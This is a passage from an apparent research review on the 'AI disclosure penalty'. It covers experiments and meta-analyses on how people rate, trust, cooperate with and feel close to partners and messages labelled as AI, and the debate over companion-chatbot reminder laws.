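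Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues then told another 190 people that the data suggested they would do better to treat the bot like a human, but this had no effect. As an everyday example of the drawback of disclosure, they mention customers who wait for a human at a help desk when a bot could have solved their problem sooner. They add that disclosure might help in other situations, since people may find it easier to give negative feedback to a bot than to a person.

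### Five games with ChatGPT

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) tested an early 2023 version of ChatGPT. In the main experiment, 2,905 people played five games, and ChatGPT sometimes made the decisions for one player. That player was a real person who received the winnings, so anyone who treated ChatGPT badly was also taking money from a human. When AI use was visible, the other player made one decision for playing with a human and another for playing with ChatGPT.

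| Game | Rules | With a human | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Payoffs as above | 56% cooperated | 49% cooperated |
| Stag hunt | Both cooperate: 8 each. Both defect: 4 each. Only one cooperates: 1 for the cooperator, 5 for the defector | 76% cooperated | 70% cooperated |
| Trust game | Both start with 5. The sender can give 2, which triples to 6, and the receiver returns as much of it as they like | 74% sent money; receivers returned 2.55 | 62% sent money; receivers returned 2.35 |
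| Ultimatum game | One player offers a share of 10. If it is below the other's minimum, both get nothing | Offered 4.81; minimum 4.12 | Offered 4.53; minimum 4.17 |
| Coordination game | Both pick one of five planets. Same planet: 5 each. Different planets: 2 each | 69% picked the most popular planet | 60% picked the most popular planet |

People acted less favourably towards ChatGPT than towards human partners in every game. Dvorak and colleagues combined the decisions into an index of how much they helped the players' payoffs. The index was 0.69 for human partners and 0.65 for ChatGPT, a small difference (d of about 0.2). Asking people to decide for both partners side by side may have made the difference larger.

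The games suggest two reasons why people cooperate less with a machine. In the stag hunt, cooperating pays more on average if the partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate, so people who cooperate less with ChatGPT probably doubt that it will cooperate. But receivers in the trust game decide how much to return if the sender has trusted them, so doubt can't explain why they gave less back. They seem to have cared less about fairness when a machine made the choice, and participants reported this in a questionnaire.

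Their doubts were misplaced, because ChatGPT always cooperated in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. A player who defected against it in the stag hunt got 5 instead of 8. Players couldn't learn this because they received no feedback between games. Having used ChatGPT before did not significantly reduce the loss, whereas experience with AI did help in Luo and colleagues' study of sales calls.

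Dvorak and colleagues also tried personalising ChatGPT by having it imitate each player's answers to seven questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency. Participants thought this made its decisions somewhat closer to the player's own wishes, but they treated it no better.

### When the machine might be there

In another version, players could secretly hand their decisions to ChatGPT, so their partners didn't know whether they faced a person or a machine. The payoff index was 0.71, no lower than the 0.69 for partners known to be human. Participants expected others to delegate, and on average players delegated 41% of their decisions. If people had cooperated less in proportion to the chance of facing a machine, the index would have dropped by about 0.02. Instead, they acted as if they were dealing with a human.

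Players also delegated to ChatGPT slightly more often when nobody would know they had done so (41% versus 38%), perhaps because they expected others to react worse if they disclosed it. Separate raters who saw only the decisions generally could not identify ChatGPT's, except in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time.

The payoffs complicate the case against disclosure. Although players treated ChatGPT more coldly, AI involvement raised average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and ultimatum game, mainly because ChatGPT was generous. Payoffs fell in the coordination game, where it rarely chose the popular planet. In some games, then, disclosure only reduced the gain from AI involvement, and players might have kept more of that gain if they had known how ChatGPT behaved.

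Reactions to machines also differ between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had people in the United States and Japan play two games with humans and artificial agents. The Americans cooperated significantly less with the agents than with humans, while the Japanese cooperated equally with both. Dvorak and colleagues' sample resembled the British population, so their results may not apply in other countries.

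How a machine behaves can also affect how much people cooperate with it. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,152 people played social dilemma games with language-model agents they could communicate with. The researchers gave the agents selfish, cooperative or fair personas, and only the fair agents got as much cooperation from people as people get from each other. Like people, the fair agents occasionally broke their promises to cooperate. The purely cooperative agents may have done worse because an agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit.

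## What happens to empathy and companionship when the partner is known to be AI?

People feel less understood by a reply when they believe AI wrote it, and less close to a conversation partner they believe is AI. These effects are moderate, and AI replies still comfort people who know their source. In experiments, people prefer to receive support from a human, but they often rate the AI's replies higher after reading them.

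### Replies to a personal problem

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with and sent each participant one reply, written by either a person or an AI model. The researchers varied the stated source independently of the actual one. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, and the AI was better at detecting emotions. However, people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. Outside raters found that the AI kept to emotional support, while the human writers were more inclined to offer practical suggestions.

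In that experiment, the benefit of the AI's replies and the penalty from the AI label roughly cancelled out. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), people felt equally heard by AI and by a human when both were correctly labelled. The AI models that wrote the replies are now several generations old, and, as with creative writing, better replies might outweigh the label.

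Raters in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' study found AI's replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from AI. But they were judging replies to other people's troubles. An outside reader may care mostly about the wording, while the person in trouble may also care whether anyone is concerned about them.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on recipients, nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. Some believed another participant was writing to them and others believed an AI was, but AI wrote every reply. People who thought a human had replied found the message more empathetic (Cohen's d = 0.34), a somewhat larger effect than the average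 penalty for creative writing. Across the studies, replies credited to humans also seemed more supportive and produced more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The pattern held for different AI models, reply lengths and delays.

The penalty depended on the kind of empathy a reply offered. Rubin and colleagues had the AI write some replies that showed understanding of the person's feelings, others that shared those feelings, and others that expressed care and a wish to help. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that replies showing understanding were rated almost the same whether they were labeled human or AI. The penalty appeared when replies claimed to share the person's feelings or to care. People seem willing to believe that an AI understands their problem, but not that it feels what they feel or cares about them.

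Rubin and colleagues also found that people who believed a human had replied rated the message lower the more they suspected that AI had helped, even though nobody had told them to suspect this. The researchers didn't assign the suspicion at random, so it may partly result from the low opinion. A reader who finds a message bland or over-polished may decide that ChatGPT helped write it.

### An independent replication

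Zhao (2025), a doctoral researcher at Stanford, repeated the first of these studies as a class project, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4 to write the replies. Zhao recruited 348 people and kept 272 after removing those who failed an attention check or got an irrelevant reply. Replies labelled as human again scored higher (d = 0.47). The write-up gives two slightly different sets of averages, which put the gap at 0.7 or 0.9 points out of 10.

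With 272 people, a d of 0.47 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. That range includes the original 0.34, so the larger effect doesn't mean that the penalty has grown. Zhao also found that the label lowered ratings of shared feeling and care but did not detectably lower ratings of understanding.

The effect of suspicion is less clear. Zhao tested whether suspecting help from the other source mattered more under the human label than under the AI label and found no detectable difference, though the sample was small for such a test. Among people who believed a human had written to them, Zhao's coefficients imply that ratings were about 0.3 points lower for each additional standard deviation of suspicion, which is probably not due to chance. The replication agrees with Rubin and colleagues on the direction of the effect but is too small to estimate its size well.

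### Choosing a human and rating the AI higher

In some of their studies, Rubin and colleagues let people choose between an immediate reply from AI and a slower one from a human. Many chose to wait. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, those who waited expected a human to understand them better, care more and make them less lonely, while those who chose AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. Some people waited even when the human would only read their story and not reply.

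Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, studied what happens after people choose between human and AI empathy. In the first two studies, participants imagined 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked a card deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI", read a reply that actually came from that source, and rated it. The third study used 16 situations, half of them happy. In the fourth, people described six situations from their own lives, chose a source for each, and later received replies to one or two of them.

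| Study | Who wrote the human replies | People | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings, on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five student research assistants | 152 | 57% | 0.89 |
| 2 | The same five | 196 | 58% | 0.84 |
| 3 | Crisis responders and writers whose replies had scored highly | 195 | 62% | 0.21 |
| 4 | Online participants, each answering one person | 148 | 58% | 0.26 |

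The ratings in the first study combine six questions about the reply, and those in the others measure how heard people felt. AI's lead in the first two studies is partly due to weak human replies, since each research assistant wrote 40 of them to imaginary people. The lead shrank by about three-quarters in the third study, where the human writers were better. It was also small in the fourth, where strangers with no special training responded to real problems.

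Choosing and rating involve different judgements, which may partly explain the mismatch that Wenger and colleagues call a paradox. People chose a source before seeing its reply, so they had to rely on what they expected from it, but they rated the reply after reading it. Expectations can't be the whole explanation, though. Participants in the first three studies read replies as they went along and could have learned that the AI's were better, but over all the rounds they still chose the human more often than not.

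Perhaps they wanted something the ratings didn't capture. If part of the value of telling someone about a death is that another person now knows about it, better wording can't provide that. The people who waited just to have a human read their story seem to have wanted this. Wenger and colleagues also found that AI did not reliably beat good human writers on how authentic the reply felt or how connected people felt to whoever wrote it.

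The preference for humans is also fairly mild. Participants chose a human 57% of the time, or in 11 or 12 of 20 situations, and about a quarter of those in the first and fourth studies picked AI most of the time. Participants in these studies gave up nothing by choosing the human, since replies from both decks arrived equally fast. The ratings are also limited because people rated AI's replies only when they had chosen AI, and they may have been more open to it then.

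Participants in all four studies thought that more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones. This is hard to reconcile with other research, such as Todasco and Cesare's, in which readers assumed that a story had taken far less work when it was attributed to an AI. Wenger and colleagues suggest that people may have answered as if the AI were human. People may also have inferred effort from how full and attentive the replies were. Under both labels, participants who perceived more effort felt more heard, and in the second and third studies this link was stronger for replies labeled as human. Apparent carelessness may therefore matter more in a human's reply than in an AI's.

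### Getting to know a partner

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, tested an exchange longer than a single reply with 492 students at German universities. They used the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering questions that become steadily more personal. Students got either eight small-talk questions or eight deep-talk questions, such as what they value most in a friend or what their most treasured memory is. After typing each answer, the student read the partner's.

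The partners' answers had been collected beforehand from six people in a laboratory and from Google's PaLM 2 model, which answered as six invented students. Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant greater closeness.

In the first study, everyone believed the partner was human. After deep talk, students felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real people (4.48 versus 3.85, d of about 0.36). After small talk, they felt closer to the human partners, but that difference could be due to chance. The AI's deep-talk answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and students felt closer to partners who used more of them. A person describing a treasured memory to a stranger may hold back for fear of how it will be received, while a language model has no such reason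 to. However, the comparison rests on only 12 sets of answers, and the people in the laboratory were not trying to make a friend.

The second study used only deep talk and told some students that the partner was an AI. Those students felt less close to the partner (3.72 against 4.17), a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations, which matches the average penalty that Raj and colleagues found for creative writing. They also wrote answers about 8% shorter, although the partner's answers were the same. Students who wrote more felt closer, so Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people feel less close to a machine because they put less into the conversation. But people may also write less because they don't warm to the partner.

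The published averages imply the two figures in the right-hand column below.

| | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers | 3.85 | About 3.7 |
| AI-written answers | 4.48 | About 3.7 |

The AI label seems to have removed the AI's advantage over humans without putting it behind them. The label also seems to have lowered scores for the AI's answers by about 0.7 points and for human answers by less than 0.2, but the difference between these drops could be due to chance. The paper's full title includes the claim that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is stronger than this result supports.

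Students felt closer to their partner over the conversation even when they knew or believed it was an AI. Their closeness rose by about 1.0 point from a baseline taken after the opening questions, compared with 1.2 points for students who thought the partner was human. This happened even though the supposed AI implausibly presented itself as a 25-year-old student with a home town and treasured memories. A labelled chatbot that talked as a chatbot might build more closeness, or it might build less because it had less to talk about.

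Kleinert and colleagues excluded anyone with mental health difficulties or in psychotherapy, so the students were also unlike many people who turn to AI for comfort. The partner never responded to anything the students had written, though responding is a large part of companionship.

### Companions whose users already know

Users of companion apps usually know from the start that they are talking to software. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, described a study of Replika to Kokal (2026) in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* Replika is made for forming relationships and advertised as AI, and its users had formed lasting friendships and romances with it while fully aware that it was AI. In *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), users described deep attachments to chatbots but denied that the chatbots had real human qualities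 such as sentience. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found that teenagers who knew a companion was artificial still felt guilt, obligation and grief over it.

Attachment to an AI companion does not guarantee a benefit, and two studies disagree on whether companions ease loneliness. In a trial described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the AI friend did no better than the journal. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, found that AI companions eased loneliness about as much as interacting with another person did.

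Neither result isolates the effect of knowing that the partner is AI, because the human and AI partners also wrote different things. A fellow student can also attend the same lectures, which an AI friend can't do however it is labelled.

### The case against repeated reminders

Laws in New York and California now require some AI companions to remind users periodically that they are not human. Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology at Michigan State University, argued against relying on such reminders in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They object to repeating the fact to people who already know it, not to honesty about what a chatbot is. Laestadius told Kokal that a chatbot should never lie about its status and that ambiguous marketing should be illegal.

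*Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), an interview with Campos-Castillo, addresses the assumption behind the laws that people will depend less on a chatbot if they are repeatedly told it isn't human. Campos-Castillo replies that attached users already know this and became attached anyway.

The evidence for that reply is mostly observational but consistent across several groups of users. Kleinert and colleagues add some experimental support, since closeness grew under an AI label. It was lower than among people who had been deceived into thinking the partner was human, which supports the lawmakers' side a little. But Replika users already know their partner is an AI, so a reminder would probably reduce closeness less for them.

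The more surprising part of the argument is that reminding people a chatbot is a machine could strengthen their attachment to it. This depends on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them or gossip, reminders therefore encourage them to confide more, and confiding makes them more attached.

The experiments here offer little support for the idea that people confide more in a partner they know is AI. In Kleinert and colleagues' second study, the AI label had no detectable effect on how much students disclosed about themselves, but it shortened their answers. In a small experiment reported in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, 22 adults talked to the same chatbot twice, introduced once as "Chatbot D12" and once as a human research assistant called Sam, and they disclosed more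 to Sam. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people benefited as much from confiding for 25 minutes whether they thought the listener was AI or human.

The questions in these experiments may have been a poor test of the premise, though. Sam's covered topics such as work, health and personal goals, and even Kleinert and colleagues' deepest questions were mild enough for a first date. Fear of judgement matters most for things people are ashamed of. Someone might prefer to share a treasured memory with a stranger but still confide an addiction or an affair to a machine.

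No study has directly tested whether reminding users that a companion is AI leads them to confide more. Users who already know this learn nothing new from the reminder, so it could only work by bringing the fact to mind as they decide what to say.

Research hasn't settled whether confiding increases attachment. Campos-Castillo cites decades of research on human relationships as evidence that it does. In Kleinert and colleagues' deep-talk conversations, however, students felt closer when the partner disclosed more. The link with their own disclosure was weaker and could be due to chance. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment lasting several weeks, in which people who had emotional conversations with an AI relied on it more than people who discussed politics with it. The gap grew from 7.2 percentage points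 in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, and the gap in how comfortable they felt sharing personal information more than doubled. This fits the idea that confiding and attachment grow together, but doesn't show that confiding comes first.

In the same experiment, making the AI more relationship-seeking increased people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6.0 percentage points and their sense of being understood by 10.3 points.

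### Reminders and distress

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that reminders could be harmful. They draw on research into a "bittersweet paradox", in which people take comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't human. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius worries that isolated people may feel "even more alone" if they are told that their only source of support isn't human.

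Interviews and user reports support the first half of this claim. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) told an AI, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because there seemed to be nobody else. In closely related experimental work by Rubin and colleagues, the same reply produced fewer positive feelings and more negative ones when people believed it came from AI. But those participants were learning the source for the first time, from a single message. Nobody has shown that established users feel worse each time a notice repeats what they already know.

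Repeated reminders that a partner is AI might affect even people who already know it. Laestadius points out that people can know something isn't human and still feel that it is slightly sentient, so a reminder might disturb the feeling without correcting a belief. Schilke and Reimann's workplace experiments offer some support, since admitting AI use lowered trust even when the audience already knew about it. This helps answer the objection that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo treat awareness as powerless to reduce attachment but able to cause pain. A reminder could cause pain without reducing attachment if the attachment doesn't depend on forgetting that the partner is AI.

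But by the same reasoning, reminders could reduce attachment. If a notice spoils a comforting conversation, some users may close the app and call a friend, which is roughly what lawmakers hope for, while others may call nobody. The outcome probably depends on whether the user has a friend to call, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most about people who have none. They fear that reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts, based on individual cases and a study in which some Replika users described feeling suicidal after the chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion. This evidence is reason for caution, but it can't show how a calmly worded notice would affect users.

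### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned companion users to be reminded, or not, that their partner is AI. The existing long trials varied other things. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and randomised whether they used voice or text and what they talked about. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had 183 people either chat with Replika or play word games for 21 days, and found no overall effect on their social lives.

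A trial of reminders would need at least two groups using the same companion, one that saw reminders regularly and one that saw only a notice at sign-up. It would have to measure attachment, confiding and mood separately, because the argument is that reminders would change all three. Average scores might also miss the most important harm. If reminders slightly helped 95 users in 100 and badly hurt the other five, the average could show a benefit.

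Laestadius told Kokal that such research is difficult because the people researchers most want to study are in emotional crisis, which a laboratory can't imitate and an ethics board is unlikely to approve. Laestadius would like the chatbot companies, which hold the relevant data, to share it with researchers and commit to publishing the findings whatever they are. Meanwhile, an expert panel of the American Psychological Association has encouraged developers to build in the notifications.

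The timing of a notice may matter as much as its wording. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes that a chatbot should tell users when a conversation has moved from practical help to emotional support, since most may not notice the change. It also proposes a warning at sign-up that regular use may weaken their preference for human support. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suspect that an emotional conversation is the worst time to remind users that a chatbot is not human, and that a reminder during a lighter exchange would do less harm. Telling users that a conversation has become emotional support may show them something about their own behaviour that they had not realised, which a reminder that the chatbot is not human usually doesn't do.

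## How large is the penalty overall, and is it fading?

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) is the broadest meta-analysis of people's resistance to AI, covering two decades of experiments. It pooled 440 effect sizes from 172 studies with 76,142 participants, nearly all of them comparing reactions to an AI with reactions to a person. The average was a Cohen's d of −0.21, meaning that people responded worse to the AI. That is close to the 0.24 that Raj and colleagues found for creative writing, and it fits the mostly small average penalties in the meta-analyses of art and news.

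If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −0.21 means about 58% of the human-label group score above the average of the AI-label group, compared with 50% if there were no penalty.

### The spread around the average

The average is fairly precise, with a plausible range from −0.29 to −0.14, but it's a poor forecast for any single new study. In Zehnle and colleagues' analysis, the prediction interval, which should contain the true effect in 95% of comparable new studies, runs from −1.20 to 0.78. At −1.20, 88% of the human-label group would score above the AI-label average, and at 0.78 only 22% would.

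The true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.5, more than twice the size of the average effect. If they form a bell curve, people respond worse to the AI in roughly two-thirds of cases and better in one-third. About half of the effects would be penalties of at least 0.2, a fifth would be preferences for AI of at least 0.2, and the rest would be close to zero.

Chance differences from small samples account for only about 4% of this variation among the measured effects. More than half of the real variation is between results in the same article, so even one research team gets quite different answers from one study or question to the next. *Mindful Meta-Analysis* (2025) argues that pooling works well when studies have similar true effects and researchers report them without bias, as when medical reviews combine trials of one treatment on one outcome. Zehnle and colleagues combined studies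 of entertainment, medicine, investing and public safety, so their average of −0.21 summarises the research literature rather than the penalty someone would face for disclosing AI use in a particular setting.

### What makes the penalty larger or smaller

Zehnle and colleagues keep their data and analysis in an online repository. The breakdown by type of AI and type of comparison is more useful than the overall figure.

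| | Effect sizes | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts largely alone | 351 | −0.28 |
| AI has limited autonomy | 86 | −0.05 |
| Compared with a human expert | 355 | −0.27 |
| Compared with a non-expert | 83 | 0.01 |
| AI performs worse than the human | 28 | −0.53 |
| AI performs equally well | 102 | −0.23 |
| AI performs better | 35 | −0.11 |

About four-fifths of the effect sizes involve a largely autonomous AI, and about four-fifths use an expert as the comparison. The average therefore mostly describes how people feel about a machine replacing a specialist. The table suggests that the penalty could be close to zero for an office worker who uses AI to tidy up a report.

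That is more optimistic than Schilke and Reimann's workplace experiments, which found that people were trusted less even when AI had only proofread their work. The results may differ because most of the pooled studies ask what people think of the AI, whereas Schilke and Reimann asked what they think of the person who used it. The rows also compare different studies, which may differ in ways other than the AI's autonomy.

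The equal-performance row comes closest to measuring a disclosure penalty. Its average is −0.23, so doubts about quality can't fully explain the penalty. For 275 of the 440 effect sizes, the researchers recorded no performance comparison, so participants may reasonably have guessed that the AI was worse.

The name given to the AI matters too. Robots did worst, at −0.83, but that figure rests on 13 effect sizes, and Lu and colleagues' meta-analysis found people more favourable to physical robots than to software. Almost half of the effect sizes concern "algorithms", and reactions to an algorithm that forecasts share prices are weak evidence of how people respond to an AI label on a poem. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants consistently preferred the word "algorithm"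 to "chatbot".

### The trend over time

Zehnle and colleagues report that resistance has faded, more in cognitive responses (such as judgements of competence) than in affective responses (feelings) or behavioural responses (choices and actions).

| Published | Effect sizes | All responses | Judgements | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 14 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
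| 2010–2014 | 29 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | No estimate |
| 2015–2019 | 97 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| From 2020 | 300 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

The fall from −0.42 to −0.12 is large. Since 2020, people on average have judged AI about as capable as the human alternative, but they still like and choose it less.

Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, a summary from the business school where Valenzuela teaches, describes a steady decline in resistance, "especially since 2022", when ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E reached the public. The decline doesn't look steady in the table, where resistance was higher in the 2010s than before. A bigger problem is that the pooled studies appeared between 2002 and 2023, so researchers must have run most of them before they or their participants had used ChatGPT. Most of the drop in resistance after 2020 therefore had some other cause.

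The penalty may have shrunk partly because researchers studied different things. Nobody ran the same experiment in 2016 and again in 2022 for this comparison. If later studies more often described AI as an assistant, the average would move towards zero without any change in people's attitudes. This difference in descriptions alone can't explain the full shift, because even a complete switch from autonomous to limited AI would move the average by only 0.23, less than the 0.30 observed. Several such changes together could explain it.

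Research on generative AI gives less reason to think the penalty is fading. Raj and colleagues found a penalty of 0.24 in experiments from 2023 and 2024, twice the meta-analysis's figure for 2020 onward. *The authenticity penalty* reports that the penalty stayed consistent over the study period, but that was only 15 months. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, wondered whether the effect would last or arose because AI was brand new to the population.

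### Does the penalty shrink in realistic studies?

Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that resistance is "often an artifact of how researchers study it" and that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but their own figures give this little support.

| Feature of the study | Effect sizes with it | Average d with it | Average d without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took place in the field | 21 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
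| Measured behaviour | 67 | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| Gave participants a real stake in their answers | 52 | −0.16 | −0.22 |
| Presented more than text | 43 | −0.26 | −0.20 |
| Recruited participants offline | 184 | −0.16 | −0.26 |
| Had each person judge both AI and human | 47 | −0.38 | −0.19 |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. Studies that measured behaviour, gave people a stake or recruited offline found somewhat smaller penalties, as the claim predicts, but field studies and those with richer materials found slightly larger ones. Field studies are the most direct test of the claim, but they supply only 21 effect sizes, and their true average could be anywhere from about −0.55 to 0.05, so the question remains open.

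Some labels lose most of their effect outside the laboratory or the web page. *A meta-analysis of the real-world impact of sustainability labeling on consumer choices* pooled 49 studies of consumers' behaviour and found an average effect of d = 0.31 online and 0.07 offline. But AI disclosure may not follow that pattern, because one of the largest penalties on record, the drop of nearly 80% in sales that Luo and colleagues found, came from a field experiment with real customers.

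### Why the average could mislead

The penalty was twice as large in studies where each person judged both AI and human work as in studies where each person saw only one. As in the art experiments, comparison probably makes the difference between the two more obvious. Seeing one text credited to AI and another to a person also makes it easier to guess the purpose of the study. Some participants will mark the AI down because they think the researchers expect it, while others will give equal marks to avoid looking prejudiced, so guessing could bias the average in either direction.

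Selective publication may also distort the estimates. In an experiment with 50 people per group, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.4 to be statistically significant. If journals published only significant penalties, every published penalty from experiments of that size would be at least about 0.4, even if the true penalty were 0.1. But a surprising preference for AI is also publishable, so selection may exaggerate the spread of results more than the average. Selection could also make the penalty appear to fade. Once algorithm aversion was well known, another demonstration of it became less interesting and a null result became more interesting, which would pull the published average towards zero.

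Missed labels pull the average penalty towards zero, so researchers often exclude participants who can't recall the label, but this can make the groups less comparable. In Todasco and Cesare's fiction experiment, 27% of the people who read one of the two stories under the human name failed the recall question, compared with 12% of everyone else. The groups that remained after the exclusions were no longer quite random.

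### Repeating earlier experiments

The best recent test comes from software engineering, where colleagues review each other's code before a company uses it. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, in which reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as less competent (d = −0.31). The penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves (d = −0.46) and was almost absent among the 41% who had (d = −0.02).

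Butler and colleagues looked for the same penalty at Microsoft, where 97.8% of their 447 participants used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, with a sentence saying whether AI had assisted. Disclosing AI assistance lowered ratings of the author's competence by a d of 0.07, which could easily be chance, and the data rule out a penalty as large as Gai's. A senior job title on the same code did raise ratings, so the engineers were paying attention to at least some information about the author.

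These results fit together well, since combining Gai's two figures in Microsoft's proportions predicts a penalty of about 0.03. They also help with a doubt about Gai's finding, that people who choose to adopt AI may have already liked it. Nearly everybody at Microsoft uses AI, so liking it in advance can hardly explain the difference between users and non-users there. The penalty may therefore fade as more of the audience uses AI. Schilke and Reimann, in contrast, found that frequent use made no difference, but they studied many kinds of work rather than one profession with its own habits.

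Butler and colleagues didn't check whether the engineers noticed the sentence about AI. If only 42% did, as in König and colleagues' study of nutrition texts, a penalty as large as Gai's among those who noticed would average about 0.12 across all the engineers, which is just small enough to be consistent with the data. The engineers also worked for a company that sells AI coding tools and had to email their results to the study coordinator, so some may have kept a low opinion of AI to themselves.

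In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) varied the stated and actual source of advice to people facing a break-up, and concluded from two experiments that evidence of a bias against AI labels was limited. In the first experiment, AI-written advice scored 4.13 out of 5 for quality under a human label and 3.91 under an AI label. That gap (d of about 0.23) is almost exactly the same size as the penalty for creative writing. It was not statistically significant, partly because the researchers had set a stricter threshold than usual, so the study is weak evidence that the penalty is fading.

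They also excluded 288 of that experiment's 931 participants for misremembering their instructions. If the groups started out equal in size, about 86% of the AI-label group remained, compared with 70% of the human-label group and half of the no-label group. People who correctly recall that nobody told them who the author was may be unusually careful readers, so the three groups are hard to compare.

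Zhao's replication of Rubin and colleagues' first empathy study also shows no sign that the penalty is fading. The label's effect on perceived empathy was larger than in the original, but its effect on a measure of shared warmth, energy and trust was slightly smaller (0.37, compared with 0.43). Zhao's participants were much older (median age 46.5, compared with an average of 28.4 in the original), so even a clear change would have been hard to attribute to time.

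New experiments, as opposed to replications, still find penalties. Sahebi and colleagues reported penalties for workplace and social media messages in April 2026. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge faulty reasoning, found that trust in a commenter averaged 3.69 with a human label, 2.93 with an AI label and 2.83 with no label. Stories in Todasco and Cesare's experiment ranked in the same order. These results suggest that some of the reported AI penalty is a bonus for a human label.

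Attitudes to AI seem to change more slowly than the meta-analysis implies. Suzuki, Tamori and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the acceptance of artificial intelligence in medicine*, gave the same questionnaire to Japanese doctors and members of the public in 2018 and 2025. It asked about AI that decides on diagnoses and treatment without a doctor. The public's willingness to use it rose from 3.23 to 3.35 out of 5 and the doctors' from 3.43 to 3.54, but neither rise was statistically significant. The public felt slightly better informed in 2025. This was a survey of opinions about a hypothetical service, so it can't show how a label would affect a patient, but repeating the same questions is the right way to measure change.

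Researchers could test whether the penalty is fading by repeating a labelling experiment with the same texts, wording and questions on new samples from the same population a few years apart. Raj and colleagues have already measured a penalty with materials that would suit this. Researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group, or 8,700 across both rounds, to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the penalty from 0.24 to 0.12.

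They would also need a group that sees no label. The gap in ratings between AI and human work could close because people come to accept AI, or because they come to suspect it everywhere and trust human work less. Only the ratings of unlabelled work would help to tell the two apart. They would also have to check in each round how many people noticed the label. If AI notices become as common as cookie banners, readers may stop noticing them, and the average penalty would fall even if those who noticed minded as much as ever.

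## Why does knowing that AI was involved lower people's judgement?

Researchers have offered five main explanations. People may infer that AI's work is worse, or that nobody put much effort into it. They may feel that the work doesn't express a real person's judgement, or that no mind felt or meant what it says. Or they may think that using AI breaks an unwritten rule about how people should do such work. All five predict that an AI label will lower ratings, so an experiment can separate them only by testing cases where their predictions differ.

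| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Inference about quality | The penalty disappears once people know that the AI does the job as well as a person |
| Low perceived effort | The penalty shrinks for an AI that works long and hard |
| Lost authenticity | AI help costs little if the ideas and judgement remain the person's own |
| Absence of a mind | The penalty is largest for claims to feel or care, and small for facts and calculations |
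| Breach of a norm | The same use of AI costs less where it is customary or has an accepted reason |

### Quality and effort

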